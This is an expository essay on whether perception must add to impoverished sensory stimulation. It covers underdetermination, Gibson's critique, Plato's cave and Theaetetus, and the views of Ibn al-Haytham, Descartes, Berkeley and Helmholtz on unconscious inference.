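# Must perception add to what the senses receive? The argument from poor stimulation and its critics

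## What does it mean to say that perception must add something to stimulation?

Theories of perception try to explain how people and other animals find out about their surroundings through the senses. Many of them start from a mismatch between what reaches the senses and what is perceived. A person looking across a room sees solid objects of definite sizes at definite distances, yet all that reaches the eye is light, which varies from point to point in intensity and wavelength. Gregory (1972), in *Seeing as thinking*, called the gap between sensory stimulation and the experience of objects "extraordinary". A long line of philosophers and psychologists has concluded that the perceiver must fill this gap from its own resources, by something like reasoning.

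Their case rests on the argument from poor stimulation: perception must add content because the stimulus is insufficient for what people perceive. Those who accept it hold that perception is indirect, meaning that it depends on inference, memory or representation to complete the stimulus. The American psychologist James Gibson (1904–1979) and his followers defend direct perception, the view that perceivers detect information about the world without any such intermediary. Both sides draw most of their examples from vision.

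Two terms recur throughout the dispute. The distal object is the thing or event in the world that someone perceives, and the proximal stimulus is the pattern of energy that reaches the sense organ. The Gestalt psychologist Fritz Heider introduced the distinction, according to the biographical memoir *James Jerome Gibson*. Neisser (1967), in *Cognitive Psychology*, illustrated it with the printed page in front of the reader. The distal object is the page itself, small mounds of ink on more reflective paper, and the proximal stimulus is the light from the page that the lens has focused on the retina.

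What people see resembles the objects around them far more than it resembles the light reaching their eyes. Proffitt (1999), in *Inferential versus Ecological Approaches to Perception*, described this as the conundrum behind the traditional view. Retinal images are flat, but objects look solid. An object's image shrinks as the object moves away and changes shape as it turns, and the light from its surface varies with the illumination, yet the object looks much the same.

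### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Any given proximal stimulus could have come from many different distal scenes. Philosophers call this underdetermination.
2. Perceivers nonetheless see one definite scene, and mostly the right one.
3. So the perceiver supplies something that the stimulus lacks.
4. What the perceiver supplies is knowledge about the world, and the perceiver applies it by inference.

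Warren (2021), a critic of this reasoning, reports in *Information Is Where You Find It* that almost any text on visual perception starts from the argument's first premise. Hermann von Helmholtz gave the conclusion its classic name, unconscious inference, in the nineteenth century, and Bayesian theories now express it in terms of probability.

Size and distance make the simplest case of underdetermination. Suppose an object 1 m wide stands 10 m away and faces the viewer squarely. The angle it takes up at the eye is

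angle = 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance)),

which comes to about 5.7 degrees. An object 2 m wide at 20 m takes up exactly the same angle. So does one 50 cm wide at 5 m, and so does anything else whose width is a tenth of its distance. Carijó (2019), in *Sobre o caráter inferencial da percepção*, gives the everyday version: a thumb can cover the moon.

Calculating the angle from an object's width and distance is the forward problem, which belongs to classical optics and has one answer. The inverse problem is to recover the object's width and distance from the angle. Because the angle gives only the ratio of width to distance, this leaves one equation with two unknowns. A problem like this, without a unique solution, is ill-posed. In *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, Poggio and Torre (1984) defined early vision as "inverse optics".

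A second piece of information is enough to solve this problem. If the distance is 10 m, the width must be 1 m. If the object is a gate that the viewer knows to be 1 m wide, the distance must be 10 m. *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* lists several sources from which a viewer could get the distance: the angle between the two eyes as they fixate the object, the focus of their lenses, and, for very large surfaces, vertical differences between the two eyes' images. These are further signals from the eyes, not knowledge about gates, so the ambiguity of the visual angle does not by itself show that everything available to the viewer is ambiguous. The viewer still needs some way to combine angle and distance, and a mistake about distance should lead to a mistake about width. Someone who takes the object to be 8 m away should take it to be 80 cm wide. *Size and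 shape constancy in consumer virtual reality* uses this link to estimate how far away things look from how large they look.

The same problem arises for lightness. The light that leaves a surface depends on how much falls on it and what share it reflects, so a surface that reflects 80% of 100 units and one that reflects 40% of 200 units send the same amount to the eye. Proffitt's example for shape is a book. A viewer sees an ordinary rectangular book, though indefinitely many solids of other shapes and sizes could project the same image. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* makes the general point that a flat image never specifies a unique three-dimensional interpretation, and that the only known way to make the problem well-posed is to constrain the interpretations allowed.

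### Which steps are facts and which are deductions

It follows from geometry that a single still image fits many scenes, and nobody in the debate denies this. Whether a single still image is the right thing to count as the stimulus is a separate, empirical question. Gibson's objection addresses this question, starting from an observer who moves.

The claim that perception is definite and mostly accurate is also empirical, and both sides commonly grant it. Michaels and Carello (1981), who reject the argument, open *Direct Perception* by observing that people usually walk without stumbling, grasp things without toppling them and often recognise a friend after decades. Some researchers dispute the accuracy. Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015), in *Will understanding vision require a wholly empirical paradigm?*, hold that perceived qualities do not line up with physical measurements at all.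 They cite the finding that a line tilted about 30 degrees from the vertical looks 10 to 15% longer than the same line laid flat. That is an error, but a small one compared with what the geometry permits, since the object at 5.7 degrees could be 50 cm wide or 4 m wide. The argument needs only that people do much better than one image on its own would allow, and errors of 10 or 15% are consistent with that.

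If the stimulus leaves many scenes open and the perceiver settles on one, the perceiver's own make-up must have contributed to the result. It follows that the perceiver supplies something, but only in a very weak sense of "something". A device that treated every object as if it stood 10 m away would assign a definite width to each visual angle by a fixed rule, without knowledge or reasoning. It would usually be wrong. To be usually right, its rule would have to suit its surroundings. The deduction therefore shows that a perceiver who is usually right has a make-up that fits its environment, but it leaves open whether that fit takes the form of stored knowledge, learned habit or plain anatomy.

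The last step therefore needs its own support. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), who defend the inferential view under the name of "the Establishment", come close to separating this step from the previous one themselves. In a passage that Carijó quotes, they reason that the properties a perceiver picks up from the light underdetermine the scene, so one has to ask what further processes produce the percept. They add that the Establishment's answer is inference. Inference is thus one possible answer to a question that underdetermination raises. Their version of this answer also assumes a good deal of theory. They take inference to be the transformation of mental representations, which makes perception a kind of computation, and nothing in the example of the 1 m object requires that.

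According to Egan's *Vision*, the philosopher George Berkeley agreed in 1709 that retinal information is insufficient for distance and size, but he explained the rest by learned association, in which people connect visual cues with what they have felt by touch and movement. Purves and colleagues accept that images conflate size, distance and orientation, but they compare perceptions to reflexes, which trial and error has shaped over evolution and within a lifetime. Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, sets out the inverse problem in the usual way but denies that the process that deals with it is genuine inference. Egan finds "inferential" a somewhat misleading blanket term for processes as different as habit, unconscious calculation and conscious reasoning. Carijó concludes that the traditional argument needs additional premises at the very least. That seems right,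 because someone could accept the first three steps and still have no reason to prefer inference to association.

### What "poor" can mean

Writers who call the stimulus poor have at least three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

A stimulus may be ambiguous. The standard example is the 5.7-degree angle, which fits both the small near object and the large far one, however exactly it is measured. A stimulus may also be incomplete, carrying no information about some part of the scene, such as the far side of a cup. In Warren's summary of the standard view, hidden surfaces, rigidity and mass are among the things lost in image formation. Finally, a stimulus may be fleeting, or noisy and therefore inexact as a measurement.

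Looking again helps with noise. If an object is known to be 10 m away, an error of a tenth of a degree in the angle changes its estimated width by less than 2 cm, and averaging several glances can remove much of that error. But averaging cannot distinguish an object 1 m wide at 10 m from one 2 m wide at 20 m. To tell them apart, the viewer needs an independent measurement or a constraint on what could be there. To see the far side of the cup, the viewer only needs to walk around the table. Incompleteness also leaves many scenes possible, since the cup could have any sort of back, but a perceiver can have no opinion about the back of a cup. The viewer does see the width of the object in front, so ambiguity gives the argument its most direct support, and showing that glimpses are brief does not establish that they are ambiguous.

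Turning an image upside down removes no information from it, and a distortion that follows a known rule can be undone. The inversion or distortion of the retinal image is therefore a weaker reason than it sounds for thinking that perception must add something to stimulation.

Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument is about how children acquire a grammar from the limited sample of language they hear, not how a perceiver gets from present stimulation to the present scene.

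### Why the stimulus looked poor to psychologists

Michaels and Carello asked why psychologists had come to think of the stimulus as poor. Their main target was information processing, then the dominant approach to perception. It describes perception as a series of stages that store and transform sensory data to produce an experience or a report. Michaels and Carello reduced this approach to two claims, that the input does not give an organism a sufficient basis for knowing its environment and that the organism supplies what is missing, usually in the form of memories. Psychologists could revise the number of memory stores or the speed of transfer between them without changing the overall theory, as long as they kept both claims.

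These contentions are older than information processing, and according to Michaels and Carello, the embellishment has not always been memory. The structuralists of the late nineteenth century held that perceptions consist of single meaningless sensations plus the memory images associated with them. The Gestalt psychologists of the twentieth century relied on innate laws of organisation instead. Kurt Koffka, one of their leaders, wondered in 1935 how such poor causes could have such rich effects. The Gestalt school is hard to classify. Michaels and Carello group it with the theories that treat the input as poor, while Egan counts it among the direct theories, because it explained perceptual structure by physical events in the brain rather than by inference. Both descriptions can be correct, since a theorist may think the input is poor and still reject inference.

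Michaels and Carello traced the claim that visual input is insufficient to three assumptions about the stimulus: that perceivers see their retinal images, that these images are frozen snapshots of the environment, and that stimuli are discrete samples in time. A theorist who makes all three assumptions will find the stimulus inadequate without doing any experiments. If vision starts from a flat image, the theorist has to explain where depth comes from. If the image is also frozen, the theorist has to explain motion too. A photograph of a moving car does not show whether the car is going forwards or backwards, though two photographs would if we knew which was taken first. And if perceiving is confined to the present moment, only memory can connect that moment with earlier ones, because the past no longer exists to be perceived.

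Michaels and Carello saw the assumptions in laboratory practice, especially in the use of the tachistoscope, a device that shows a display for a fraction of a second. They also saw them in the idea of iconic memory, a copy of the retinal image that later stages work on. They conceded that many theorists would reject the idea of a frozen snapshot, but thought that almost all accepted discrete sampling.

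This diagnosis comes from opponents of the doctrine. Michaels and Carello dedicated their book to Gibson's memory and wrote it to win readers for his approach. Neisser defended the doctrine in *Cognitive Psychology*, which they quote as an apt statement of it. He wrote that people have no immediate access to the world, and that whatever they know of it has come through the sense organs and through systems that "interpret and reinterpret sensory information". He described the patterns of light at the retina as one-sided, shifting radically several times a second, and new at every moment. In his view, they bear little resemblance to the real object or to the object of experience that the perceiver will construct from them. He defined the study of visual cognition as the study of how a perceived world comes out of so "unpromising" a beginning.

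Neisser plainly makes both contentions. He also uses the idea of the snapshot. On a later page, which Michaels and Carello quote, he calls for an integrative process to turn "fleeting and discontinuous retinal snapshots" into a stable world. The claim that perceivers see their retinal images fits him less well, because nobody in his opening account looks at an image. Michaels and Carello partly allow for this in a footnote, where they extend the charge to any theory that starts from the retinal mosaic. The charge does apply to Neisser in that milder form.

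Their quotation also omits Neisser's remark, just before the list of faults, that retinal patterns are "not the least bit like eidola", the faint copies of objects that, on an ancient theory, enter the mind directly. In that passage he is rejecting the idea that the stimulus is a copy of the object. He is right, but a pattern can carry information about an object without resembling it, as a bar code identifies a tin of soup. The other faults he lists are that the patterns are incomplete and fleeting. He does not mention there the problem of the 1 m and 2 m objects, where one pattern has many possible sources.

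Neisser later had doubts of his own. In *Perceiving, Anticipating, and Imagining*, which began as a 1975 talk, he still described perceiving as constructive, but admitted that this description avoids the basic question: "how do we know just what to construct?" People usually see sizes, shapes and positions quite accurately, which suggested to him that the available optical information is specific enough to permit only the right construction. If so, he wrote, the notion of construction seems almost superfluous. He kept the notion because he thought a theory of perception also has to describe the structures in the perceiver that accept and use the information.

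## Is Plato's cave an early version of the argument?

In *Republic*, a dialogue from about 380 BC, Plato (about 428–348 BC) has his teacher Socrates describe prisoners in a cave who have seen only shadows all their lives. Several modern writers use the story to illustrate the gap between what reaches the senses and what is in the world. Plato's text gives less support than the image alone for counting the story as the first statement of the argument from poor stimulation.

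### What the prisoners see

Socrates introduces the cave (514a) as a comparison for what education and the lack of it do to human nature. The prisoners have lived since childhood in an underground dwelling with a wide entrance, far above them, that is open to the daylight. Fetters on their legs and necks keep them in place and stop them turning their heads. A fire burns above and behind them. A road runs between the fire and the prisoners, with a low wall along it like the screen in front of puppeteers. People walk along the road carrying statues of humans and animals, made of stone, wood and other materials. The statues stick up above the wall, and the fire throws their shadows on the rock in front of the prisoners. They have seen only shadows, even of themselves and one another. Some of the carriers talk, and if the rock echoes their voices, the prisoners will think that the passing shadow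 is speaking.

Scholars disagree about the wording of the line that says what the prisoners would be naming if they could talk together. In C. D. C. Reeve's 2004 translation of Plato's *Republic*, they would assume that their words applied to the things they see passing in front of them. In Paul Shorey's translation from the 1930s, they would suppose that they were naming "the passing objects". Shorey explains in a note that the Greek for "passing" is deliberately ambiguous between the shadows and the statues that cast them. On his reading, the prisoners mean the shadows, but the names really belong to the statues. He still considers it quite certain that the general meaning is that the prisoners take the shadows to be the realities.

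Then someone frees one prisoner and makes him stand up, turn his neck, walk and look towards the light. All of this hurts, and the glare keeps him from seeing the things whose shadows he used to see. When his liberator points to each passing statue and asks what it is, he cannot answer, and he thinks the shadows were more real. Someone then drags him up the steep path into the sunlight, where his eyes need time to adjust. He can make out shadows first, then reflections in water, then the things themselves, then the night sky, and at last the sun. He concludes that the sun governs the visible world and is in some way the cause of all that he and the others used to see.

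At 516c–d Socrates imagines that the prisoners gave honours and prizes to whoever was sharpest at identifying the shadows and best remembered which usually came earlier, later or together, and so could best predict what was coming. The freed man would not want such prizes. If he went back down, his eyes would be full of darkness and he would do badly at identifying the shadows. The others would laugh at him and kill anyone who tried to release them.

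Socrates also explains what the story means. The prison stands for the region that sight reveals, the fire for the power of the sun, and the climb for the soul's ascent to the intelligible region, which contains the things people grasp by thought. The last thing the soul sees there is the form of the good. He adds that only a god knows whether this is true.

### Where the comparison with perception breaks down

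It is easy to map the cave onto the modern argument. The shadow is the proximal stimulus, the statue is the distal object, and the rock face does the work of the retina. Even the geometry fits. If the fire is small and the statue stands parallel to the rock, then

shadow height = statue height × (distance from fire to rock ÷ distance from fire to statue).

Plato's cave illustrates underdetermination, the first step of the argument, because different objects can cast the same shadow. If the rock where the shadows fall is 20 m from the fire, a statue 50 cm high and 5 m from the fire casts a shadow 2 m high, and so does a statue 1 m high and 10 m from the fire. The outline doesn't determine the solid shape either, since a flat wooden cut-out could cast the same shadow as a full statue.

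But Plato never makes this point, and the layout of his cave reduces the ambiguity. All the carriers use the same road, so the statues pass at much the same distance from the fire, and taller statues cast taller shadows. A prisoner who knew about the statues could estimate their relative heights quite well, but the prisoners can't do this because none of them suspects there are any statues.

The comparison fails altogether at the next step, which says that perceivers mostly see the right scene. Plato's prisoners receive poor input and form a poor view of the world, so there is no success to explain. They also don't supply the missing objects. If they reasoned as inferential theorists say the visual system does, they would infer that solid objects cast the flat shadows, but Plato assumes that someone who receives only shadows will believe only in shadows.

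The competition for prizes comes closest to inference. The contestants use memory to go beyond the present stimulus, and Shorey notes that their skill anticipates David Hume's view that we know causes only as regular sequences. But they only predict one shadow from another. If a horse's shadow has usually followed a jar's, a prisoner who sees the jar's shadow can predict the horse's without any opinion about what casts either. On modern predictive theories, perceivers also predict their next stimulus, but they do so by estimating its hidden causes in the world.

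Plato was also drawing a different contrast. The proximal stimulus and the distal object both belong to the visible world, since the light at the eye and the book on the table are both physical, but Plato's comparison puts the whole visible world in the prison. Shorey describes the cave as a proportion in which shadows stand to real objects as the world we perceive stands to the world of thought. Someone who saw the size, shape and distance of every tree perfectly would still be a prisoner. Better eyesight would not help the people Socrates goes on to describe, who dispute in courtrooms about "the shadows of justice" without ever having seen justice itself.

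The prisoner's escape from the cave also differs from perceptual inference. He is forced to turn round and climb, and getting better at the guessing game would bring him no nearer to the exit. Socrates draws the lesson for education at 518b–d. He says that everyone already has the power to learn, but that it faces the wrong way. The whole soul must turn to redirect it, as if an eye could turn from darkness to light only with the whole body. He rejects the claim of some teachers that they put knowledge into souls that lack it, like sight into blind eyes. On this account, learning requires a change of direction, not an addition to what the learner receives.

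Readers from other fields have also taken the story to be about ignorance and education. DeNicola, in *Plato's Cave and the Stubborn Persistence of Ignorance*, reads it as depicting people who do not know the limits of their knowledge. An article in Physics World divides the story into three steps of education and criticizes science writers who reinterpret it too freely to fit modern physics. Theorists of perception who treat the cave as a forerunner of the argument from poor stimulation do much the same.

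### Plato on what the senses cannot deliver

Plato discusses elsewhere what the senses can and cannot do, including in a passage soon after the cave. At 523a–b Socrates looks for studies that draw the mind towards thinking. He says that some perceptions do not call on the understanding, because the judgement of the senses is "itself adequate", while others do, because the senses give no sound result. His companion Glaucon takes him to mean things seen in the distance and illusionist paintings, which are the cases a modern theorist of vision would choose. Socrates replies that Glaucon has missed the point, and that he means perceptions that deliver opposites together. A person who looks at three fingers sees each one as a finger and has no reason to question that. But the ring finger looks large beside the little finger and small beside the middle one, which makes the person ask what largeness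 is. Plato therefore treats ordinary sight as good enough for recognising a finger.

In Book X, at 602c–603a, Plato does take up Glaucon's kind of case. The same thing looks bigger from nearby than from far off, and a straight stick looks bent in water. He proposes correcting such appearances by measuring, counting and weighing, which is the work of the reasoning part of the soul. This correction is deliberate, and the stick still looks bent while one makes it. Helmholtz put the correction inside perception, so that a person sees the corrected result.

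The *Theaetetus*, a later dialogue, is a better candidate for an early version of the argument than any of these passages. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, has proposed that knowledge is perception, and at 184–187 Socrates persuades him to give up the idea. Socrates first asks whether people see with their eyes or through them. He says it would be strange if many senses sat inside us like soldiers in a wooden horse and did not all lead to some single thing, a soul or whatever one should call it. We perceive with that single thing, he says, and use the senses as its instruments.

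Each sense has its own objects, since nobody can hear a colour or see a sound. Yet we can think that a sound and a colour both exist, that they differ from each other, and that together they are two. Neither sight nor hearing can supply this thought, because neither has access to both objects. There is also no other organ for existence, difference and number, as there is a tongue for saltiness. Theaetetus concludes that the soul examines these common features by itself. It perceives hardness and softness through touch, but it has to compare them to judge that they are opposites. Socrates adds that humans and animals have sensations by nature from birth, while those who learn to calculate what these sensations amount to at all do so slowly, through trouble and education. Knowledge therefore lies in reasoning about the sensations (*syllogismos* in Greek), not in the sensations themselves.

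This does resemble the second half of the modern argument. The senses alone are insufficient for something that people manage to do, so the soul must contribute by reasoning. The cave has nothing comparable. I would not take the likeness much further, however, because the insufficiency is of a different kind. The angle of 5.7 degrees at the eye gives a viewer some information about an object's width but is compatible with too many widths. On Plato's account, no sense could detect difference or number, however exact or plentiful the information it provided. He also separates reasoning from perceiving. Newborn children and animals perceive without reasoning, he says, and he needs the separation to show that perception is not knowledge. An inferential theorist, by contrast, holds that even an infant or a cat needs something like inference to see a solid object at a distance.

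The *Theaetetus* is therefore the closer precursor, but only of the idea that the mind adds something by reasoning, not of the idea that stimuli are ambiguous. Plato does not combine the two ideas in any text.

### What modern writers take from the cave

Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive theories of the brain, uses the cave in *Busting Out* (2017). Cocks (2016) reproduces the passage in *The cave*, a blog post about persistent pain. Clark writes that the prisoners cannot directly perceive events and must "guess at the world" from distorted shadows. This makes them inferential perceivers, whereas Plato's prisoners guess only at the next shadow. Clark contrasts the prisoners, who are chained and cannot intervene in what they watch, with human agents, who can act on the world. He argues that a predictive brain need not be a mind shut up in a skull, and that the body and action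 help to constitute a person's knowing contact with the world.

The essay *Senses of Reality Through the Ages*, written for the textbook *Sensation & Perception*, uses the cave for a different purpose, to show how much our idea of reality depends on what the senses can pick up. Its examples include the ultraviolet patterns that bees see in flowers and the infrared that pit vipers use to find prey, neither of which humans can see. These are cases of incomplete stimulation, but the human visual system does not fill in the ultraviolet by inference. According to the essay, people are also not as limited as the prisoners.

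*Is the world as we see it?*, an introductory chapter for first-year students in Uruguay, opens with the cave and later compares it to frog vision. A frog will try to catch any small object that moves like an insect, and a 1959 study found that the fibres of its optic nerve signal only a few specific patterns to the brain. Here too, the comparison is about what a nervous system leaves out. The chapter discusses the ambiguity of images later, as a separate problem.

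One critic of the inferential tradition seems to blame Plato for it. In *An Ecological Approach to Cognitive Science* (1996), Sanders wrote that the "bonds" holding back cognitive science are much older than René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher usually blamed for them, and added in a footnote that the picture behind them is as old as Plato. The talk of bonds that are hard to break recalls the cave, but the paper never mentions it. Sanders objects to the idea of a central, internal mind that controls a bodily machine, and says little about whether stimulation is poor. Plato's *Theaetetus* fits that objection better than the cave does, because it describes a single inner something that uses the eyes and ears as instruments.

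Michaels and Carello attack the doctrine of poor input, but their history of it does not go back to Plato, and their book's name index has no entry for him. Neither work supports the claim that the doctrine began with Plato's cave.

### The chains and the poverty of the stimulus

The cave has been more useful to the critics, because it shows clearly why the prisoners' stimulation is poor. The world around them is full of information: there are statues to walk around, carriers to talk to and a fire to look at. The prisoners miss all of it because they cannot turn their heads. Van Gerwen (2016), in the philosophical notes *Plato's Cave*, complains that the story therefore fails as a picture of ordinary perception, since people perceive with their whole bodies and several senses at once. He observes that the chained prisoners would have to reason hard to make sense of what they see, while the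 freed one only has to get used to what his senses deliver. He finds no hint in the story that reasoning does better than the senses.

That last claim goes too far, since the freed prisoner reasons that the sun is the cause of what he used to see. Van Gerwen's case for the senses also needs some repair, because Plato's echo is a counterexample to it. He argues that sight, hearing and touch organise space so differently that the same circumstances could not fool two of them in the same way, and that agreement between them therefore proves that a perceived thing is real. But the prisoners see a shadow on the rock and hear a voice from the rock, so the two senses agree, even though the shadow is not speaking. A second sense does not help them while both senses receive only what comes from the wall. Touching the rock or looking behind them would help more.

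According to Proffitt, Gibson held that optical information can be enough for perception if, and only if, the observer is free to move and explore. A Gibsonian can therefore agree that the prisoners' stimulation is poor but deny that this has any bearing on people who can walk about. The objection also applies to laboratory experiments with a tachistoscope, where the brief flash restricts viewers much as the fetters restrict the prisoners.

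A defender of the argument can answer that movement brings more stimulation, but the viewer must still interpret it. The object 1 m wide at 10 m and the one 2 m wide at 20 m both fill 5.7 degrees. If the viewer steps 1 m closer, the near object grows to about 6.4 degrees and the far one to about 6.0, so the step lets the viewer distinguish two cases that look the same from a fixed position. But if the far object rolled 1 m towards the viewer during the step, it would also reach 6.4 degrees. To tell the cases apart from these angles, the viewer needs some measure of the step and some reason to treat the object as stationary. Whether such alternatives remain open in a real scene, with ground and many other objects in view, is an empirical question that we cannot settle by considering the cave.

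Jakob Hohwy, another philosopher who defends predictive theories, gives a more radical answer. In *The self-evidencing brain*, he describes action as more a process of inference on sensory input than a direct coupling with the environment. On this view, the freed prisoner still has only the effects of things on his senses to work from, though he now has many more of them. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), Hohwy argues that even when a theory gives action its full role, the sceptical worry remains that the causes of our sensations might be quite unlike what we suppose. *Of Bayes and Bullets* rejects the starting point that Hohwy shares with Clark, which it describes as a dualist account of information, and holds that perceptual content emerges only in the interaction between organism and environment.

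Helmholtz's own answer would have been less drastic. In a passage Proffitt quotes, he says that young children learn what their visual images mean by handling their toys, looking at them for hours from all sides and trying to break them. A chained child could do none of this, so Helmholtz, like Gibson, would expect the prisoners to see badly. But Gibson would say that the freed prisoner gains access to better information by moving, while Helmholtz would say that he gains the experience he needs to interpret the images he receives.

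## How did the claim pass from early optics into psychology?

The idea that people see by interpreting what reaches the eye is older than Helmholtz. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces unconscious inference to the mathematician Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote more than 800 years before him. In the centuries between, Descartes held that the mind works out distance by geometry, while Berkeley held that it learns to associate distance with other sensations.

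### Judgements too quick to notice

Ibn al-Haytham (about 965–1040), whom Europeans called Alhacen or Alhazen, wrote an *Optics* that became known in Europe in the thirteenth century. According to Harvard Magazine's *Ibn al-Haytham* (2003), it combined experiments on light and geometrical proofs with "constant forays into the psychology of visual perception". In its second book he lists 22 properties that people see, including distance, size, shape, number, motion and beauty. He holds that sensation alone delivers only light and colour, and that a faculty of judgement supplies the rest by recognising something familiar or by inference.

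Ibn al-Haytham also explains why nobody notices these judgements. A practised reader recognises at a glance a common word that they once had to spell out. In the same way, a judgement made many times turns into recognition, which takes hardly any time. To notice the judgement, people would have to make a second one about the first, which they rarely do while looking at something. He thought that even a child who picks the prettier of two pieces of fruit has compared them and drawn a conclusion, without knowing what a conclusion is.

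He resolved the ambiguity of the object that fills 5.7 degrees by proposing that judgement combines the angle with distance. He argued that people can judge a moderate distance when they see an unbroken row of familiar things between themselves and the object, such as ground they have often walked over. In a test he described, a viewer looks through a hole that hides the ground and sees two walls, one well behind the other, which look close together or even touching. The test supports his view that people use the ground to judge distance, but someone who responded to the ground out of habit, without any judgement, would make the same mistake.

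He came first, but that does not show that later writers took the idea from him. Historians have recognised the importance of his theory of vision, the neurophysiologist Charles Gross concludes, but his psychology of perception and its influence still need research.

### Descartes's sticks and Berkeley's blush

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out how the eye forms an image on the retina. In his *Optics* (1637), Descartes told readers how to see such an image by cutting away the back of an ox's eye and fixing the eye in a hole in a shutter. He warned them not to suppose that the mind looks at this picture with a second pair of eyes inside the brain. On his account, the image sets nerves in motion, and this motion reaches the brain and causes sensations that need not resemble it.

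To explain how people see distance, he compared the two eyes to a blind man who holds two sticks so that their tips meet at an object. The man does not know how long the sticks are. He knows only the gap between his hands and the angle that each stick makes with the line joining them, but from these he can tell where the tips are, "as if by a natural geometry". If the two angles are equal,

distance = (gap between the hands ÷ 2) × tan(angle).

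With his hands 60 cm apart and both sticks at 80 degrees, the tips meet about 1.7 m away. For a sighted person, the lines of sight take the place of the sticks. If the eyes are 6 cm apart, the lines meet at an angle of about 0.34 degrees when the object is 10 m away and 0.17 degrees when it is 20 m away. So a viewer with two eyes could in principle tell the 1 m object from the 2 m one, provided something in the viewer registers a difference of a sixth of a degree. Descartes added that a viewer could do the same with one eye by looking from two positions, as surveyors do.

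In his replies to critics of the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes attributed the perception of size, shape and distance to reasoning. He said people credit it to the senses because they have made these judgements since childhood and now make them very quickly out of habit. This is close to Ibn al-Haytham's explanation. Egan points out that such geometric models do not explain how the visual system comes to know the distance between the eyes. Nobody perceives that distance, and it changes as a child grows. A child with eyes 5 cm apart who calculated with an adult's 6 cm would take an object at 10 m to be 12 m away.

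Berkeley's *Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709) also starts from geometry. Distance, in the words Egan quotes, is "a line directed end-wise to the eye". It projects a single point on the retina, which is the same however long the line is. Berkeley concluded that nobody sees distance immediately. But he denied that people calculate it, because no one judging a distance is aware of any angles, and the lines exist only in mathematicians' diagrams. Viewers do feel their eyes turn inwards as something comes close, or the strain of focusing on it, and they learn from experience to connect these feelings with how far they have to reach or walk. Berkeley compared this to seeing shame in a blush. A red face has no necessary connection with shame, and a person who had never known the two to occur together would not see shame in it.

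Descartes compared judging distance with two eyes to a blind man holding two sticks, where the gap between his hands and the angles of the sticks determine where the tips meet. Berkeley thought we instead learn by association that the feeling of turning our eyes inward means "near". If that feeling had always accompanied distant things, it would have come to suggest "far". Learning this way therefore requires no knowledge of how far apart the eyes are, and a child can keep adjusting the association while growing.

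Berkeley's appeal to what people are aware of is weaker, since Descartes had already said that habit hides the reasoning. Berkeley's geometrical argument also covers only a single point seen by a single, stationary eye. The ground between the viewer and the object does not lie end-on to the eye. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above it, the ground 10 m away is about 9 degrees below eye level and the ground 20 m away is about 4.6 degrees below. According to Egan, recent work on infants has also undermined the claim that ideas of distance come from touch.

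### Helmholtz's signs

Touch needs interpreting as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example of a grain of sand. A person who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain under each thinks there are two grains. If the person puts the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may give the same sensations, but the person now thinks there is only one grain. The difference comes from the person's awareness of where the fingers are.

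Helmholtz's teacher, the physiologist Johannes Müller, had argued that the kind of sensation a person has depends on which nerve is active, not on what stimulated it. Helmholtz listed some of the evidence in *The Facts in Perception*, an 1878 address. Pressure on the eyeball or an electric current through the eye makes people see light. The same vibrations from a hot body produce light in the eye and warmth in the skin. De Kock (2014), in *Hermann von Helmholtz's Empirico-Transcendentalism Reconsidered*, calls the consequence "sensory underdetermination". This underdetermination goes further than the ambiguity of size and distance, because a flash on its own doesn't even show that there was any light.

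Helmholtz concluded that a sensation is a sign of its cause and not an image of it. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, as a statue has the shape of the person, whereas a sign need not resemble its object as long as like objects produce like signs under like circumstances. Different signs therefore indicate different influences, but the same sign can have different causes. In Helmholtz's own example, a mixture of red and greenish blue light can look exactly the same white as a mixture of yellow and ultramarine.

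Signs can still convey the order of events. If a kind of berry develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people who eat it will find that the red colour and the sweet taste go together, though neither sensation resembles a pigment or a sugar. Helmholtz therefore held that sensations give people a true image of the laws by which things happen, and so are not mere illusion.

### From past cases to the present object

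In his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, completed in 1867, Helmholtz gave a general rule for how a perceiver gets from the sign to the object. He held that people perceive whatever objects would have to be there to produce the same impression on the nerves if they were using their eyes in the normal way.

Pressing gently on the outer corner of a closed eye illustrates the rule. A patch of light appears on the side towards the nose, because the finger stimulates the outer part of the retina, which light normally reaches from the nose's side. The viewer sees what would normally have caused the impression, even though pressure caused it this time.

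Helmholtz wrote that the mental operations that lead people to judge that an object is present are generally unconscious, but that "in their results, they are similar to an inference" (translated by Patton in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*). They start from an effect on the senses and arrive at the idea of a cause. In 1878 he described the inference as having two premises. The major premise comes from a series of past experiences, which the person has long since forgotten and may never have put into words. The minor premise is the new impression. For the closed eye, the major premise would be that activity in the outer part of the retina has accompanied something bright on the side toward the nose, and the minor premise would be that this part is active now.

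The major premise is a generalisation from cases, so the reasoning is inductive and can fail. De Kock finds that Helmholtz took parts of this from John Stuart Mill's account of induction. Mill held that people reason from particular cases to further particular cases, and that the general statement in between only records them. On that view, a child can make such inferences without having formulated any law of optics. Helmholtz contrasted ordinary seeing, which relies only on past cases, with the work of an astronomer who consciously applies the laws of optics to calculate the positions of stars from their apparent positions at different times.

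Helmholtz remembered making a mistake of this kind as a child. He saw people on a church tower in Potsdam, took them for dolls and asked his mother to reach up and get them. A 1.7 m tall man at 50 m fills the same visual angle as a 17 cm doll at 5 m. In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer says Helmholtz learned from the experience that size and distance have to be inferred from uncertain cues, and he describes perception on this theory as a kind of bet. The story fits the theory well, since a small child would have had little experience of seeing people high above the street. But it is only one anecdote, and Berkeley could have explained the mistake by an association the boy had not yet formed.

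Past cases also include the results of people's own movements. Helmholtz imagined an observer with no experience facing a set of objects at rest. The observer moves an eye or a hand and the sensations change, then reverses the movement and the earlier sensations return. After many such trials, the observer concludes by induction that the objects were there all along, even when they were out of sight or reach. Helmholtz also pointed out that a person can learn far less about the face on a medal by resting a hand on it than by tracing it, even with only the point of a pencil.

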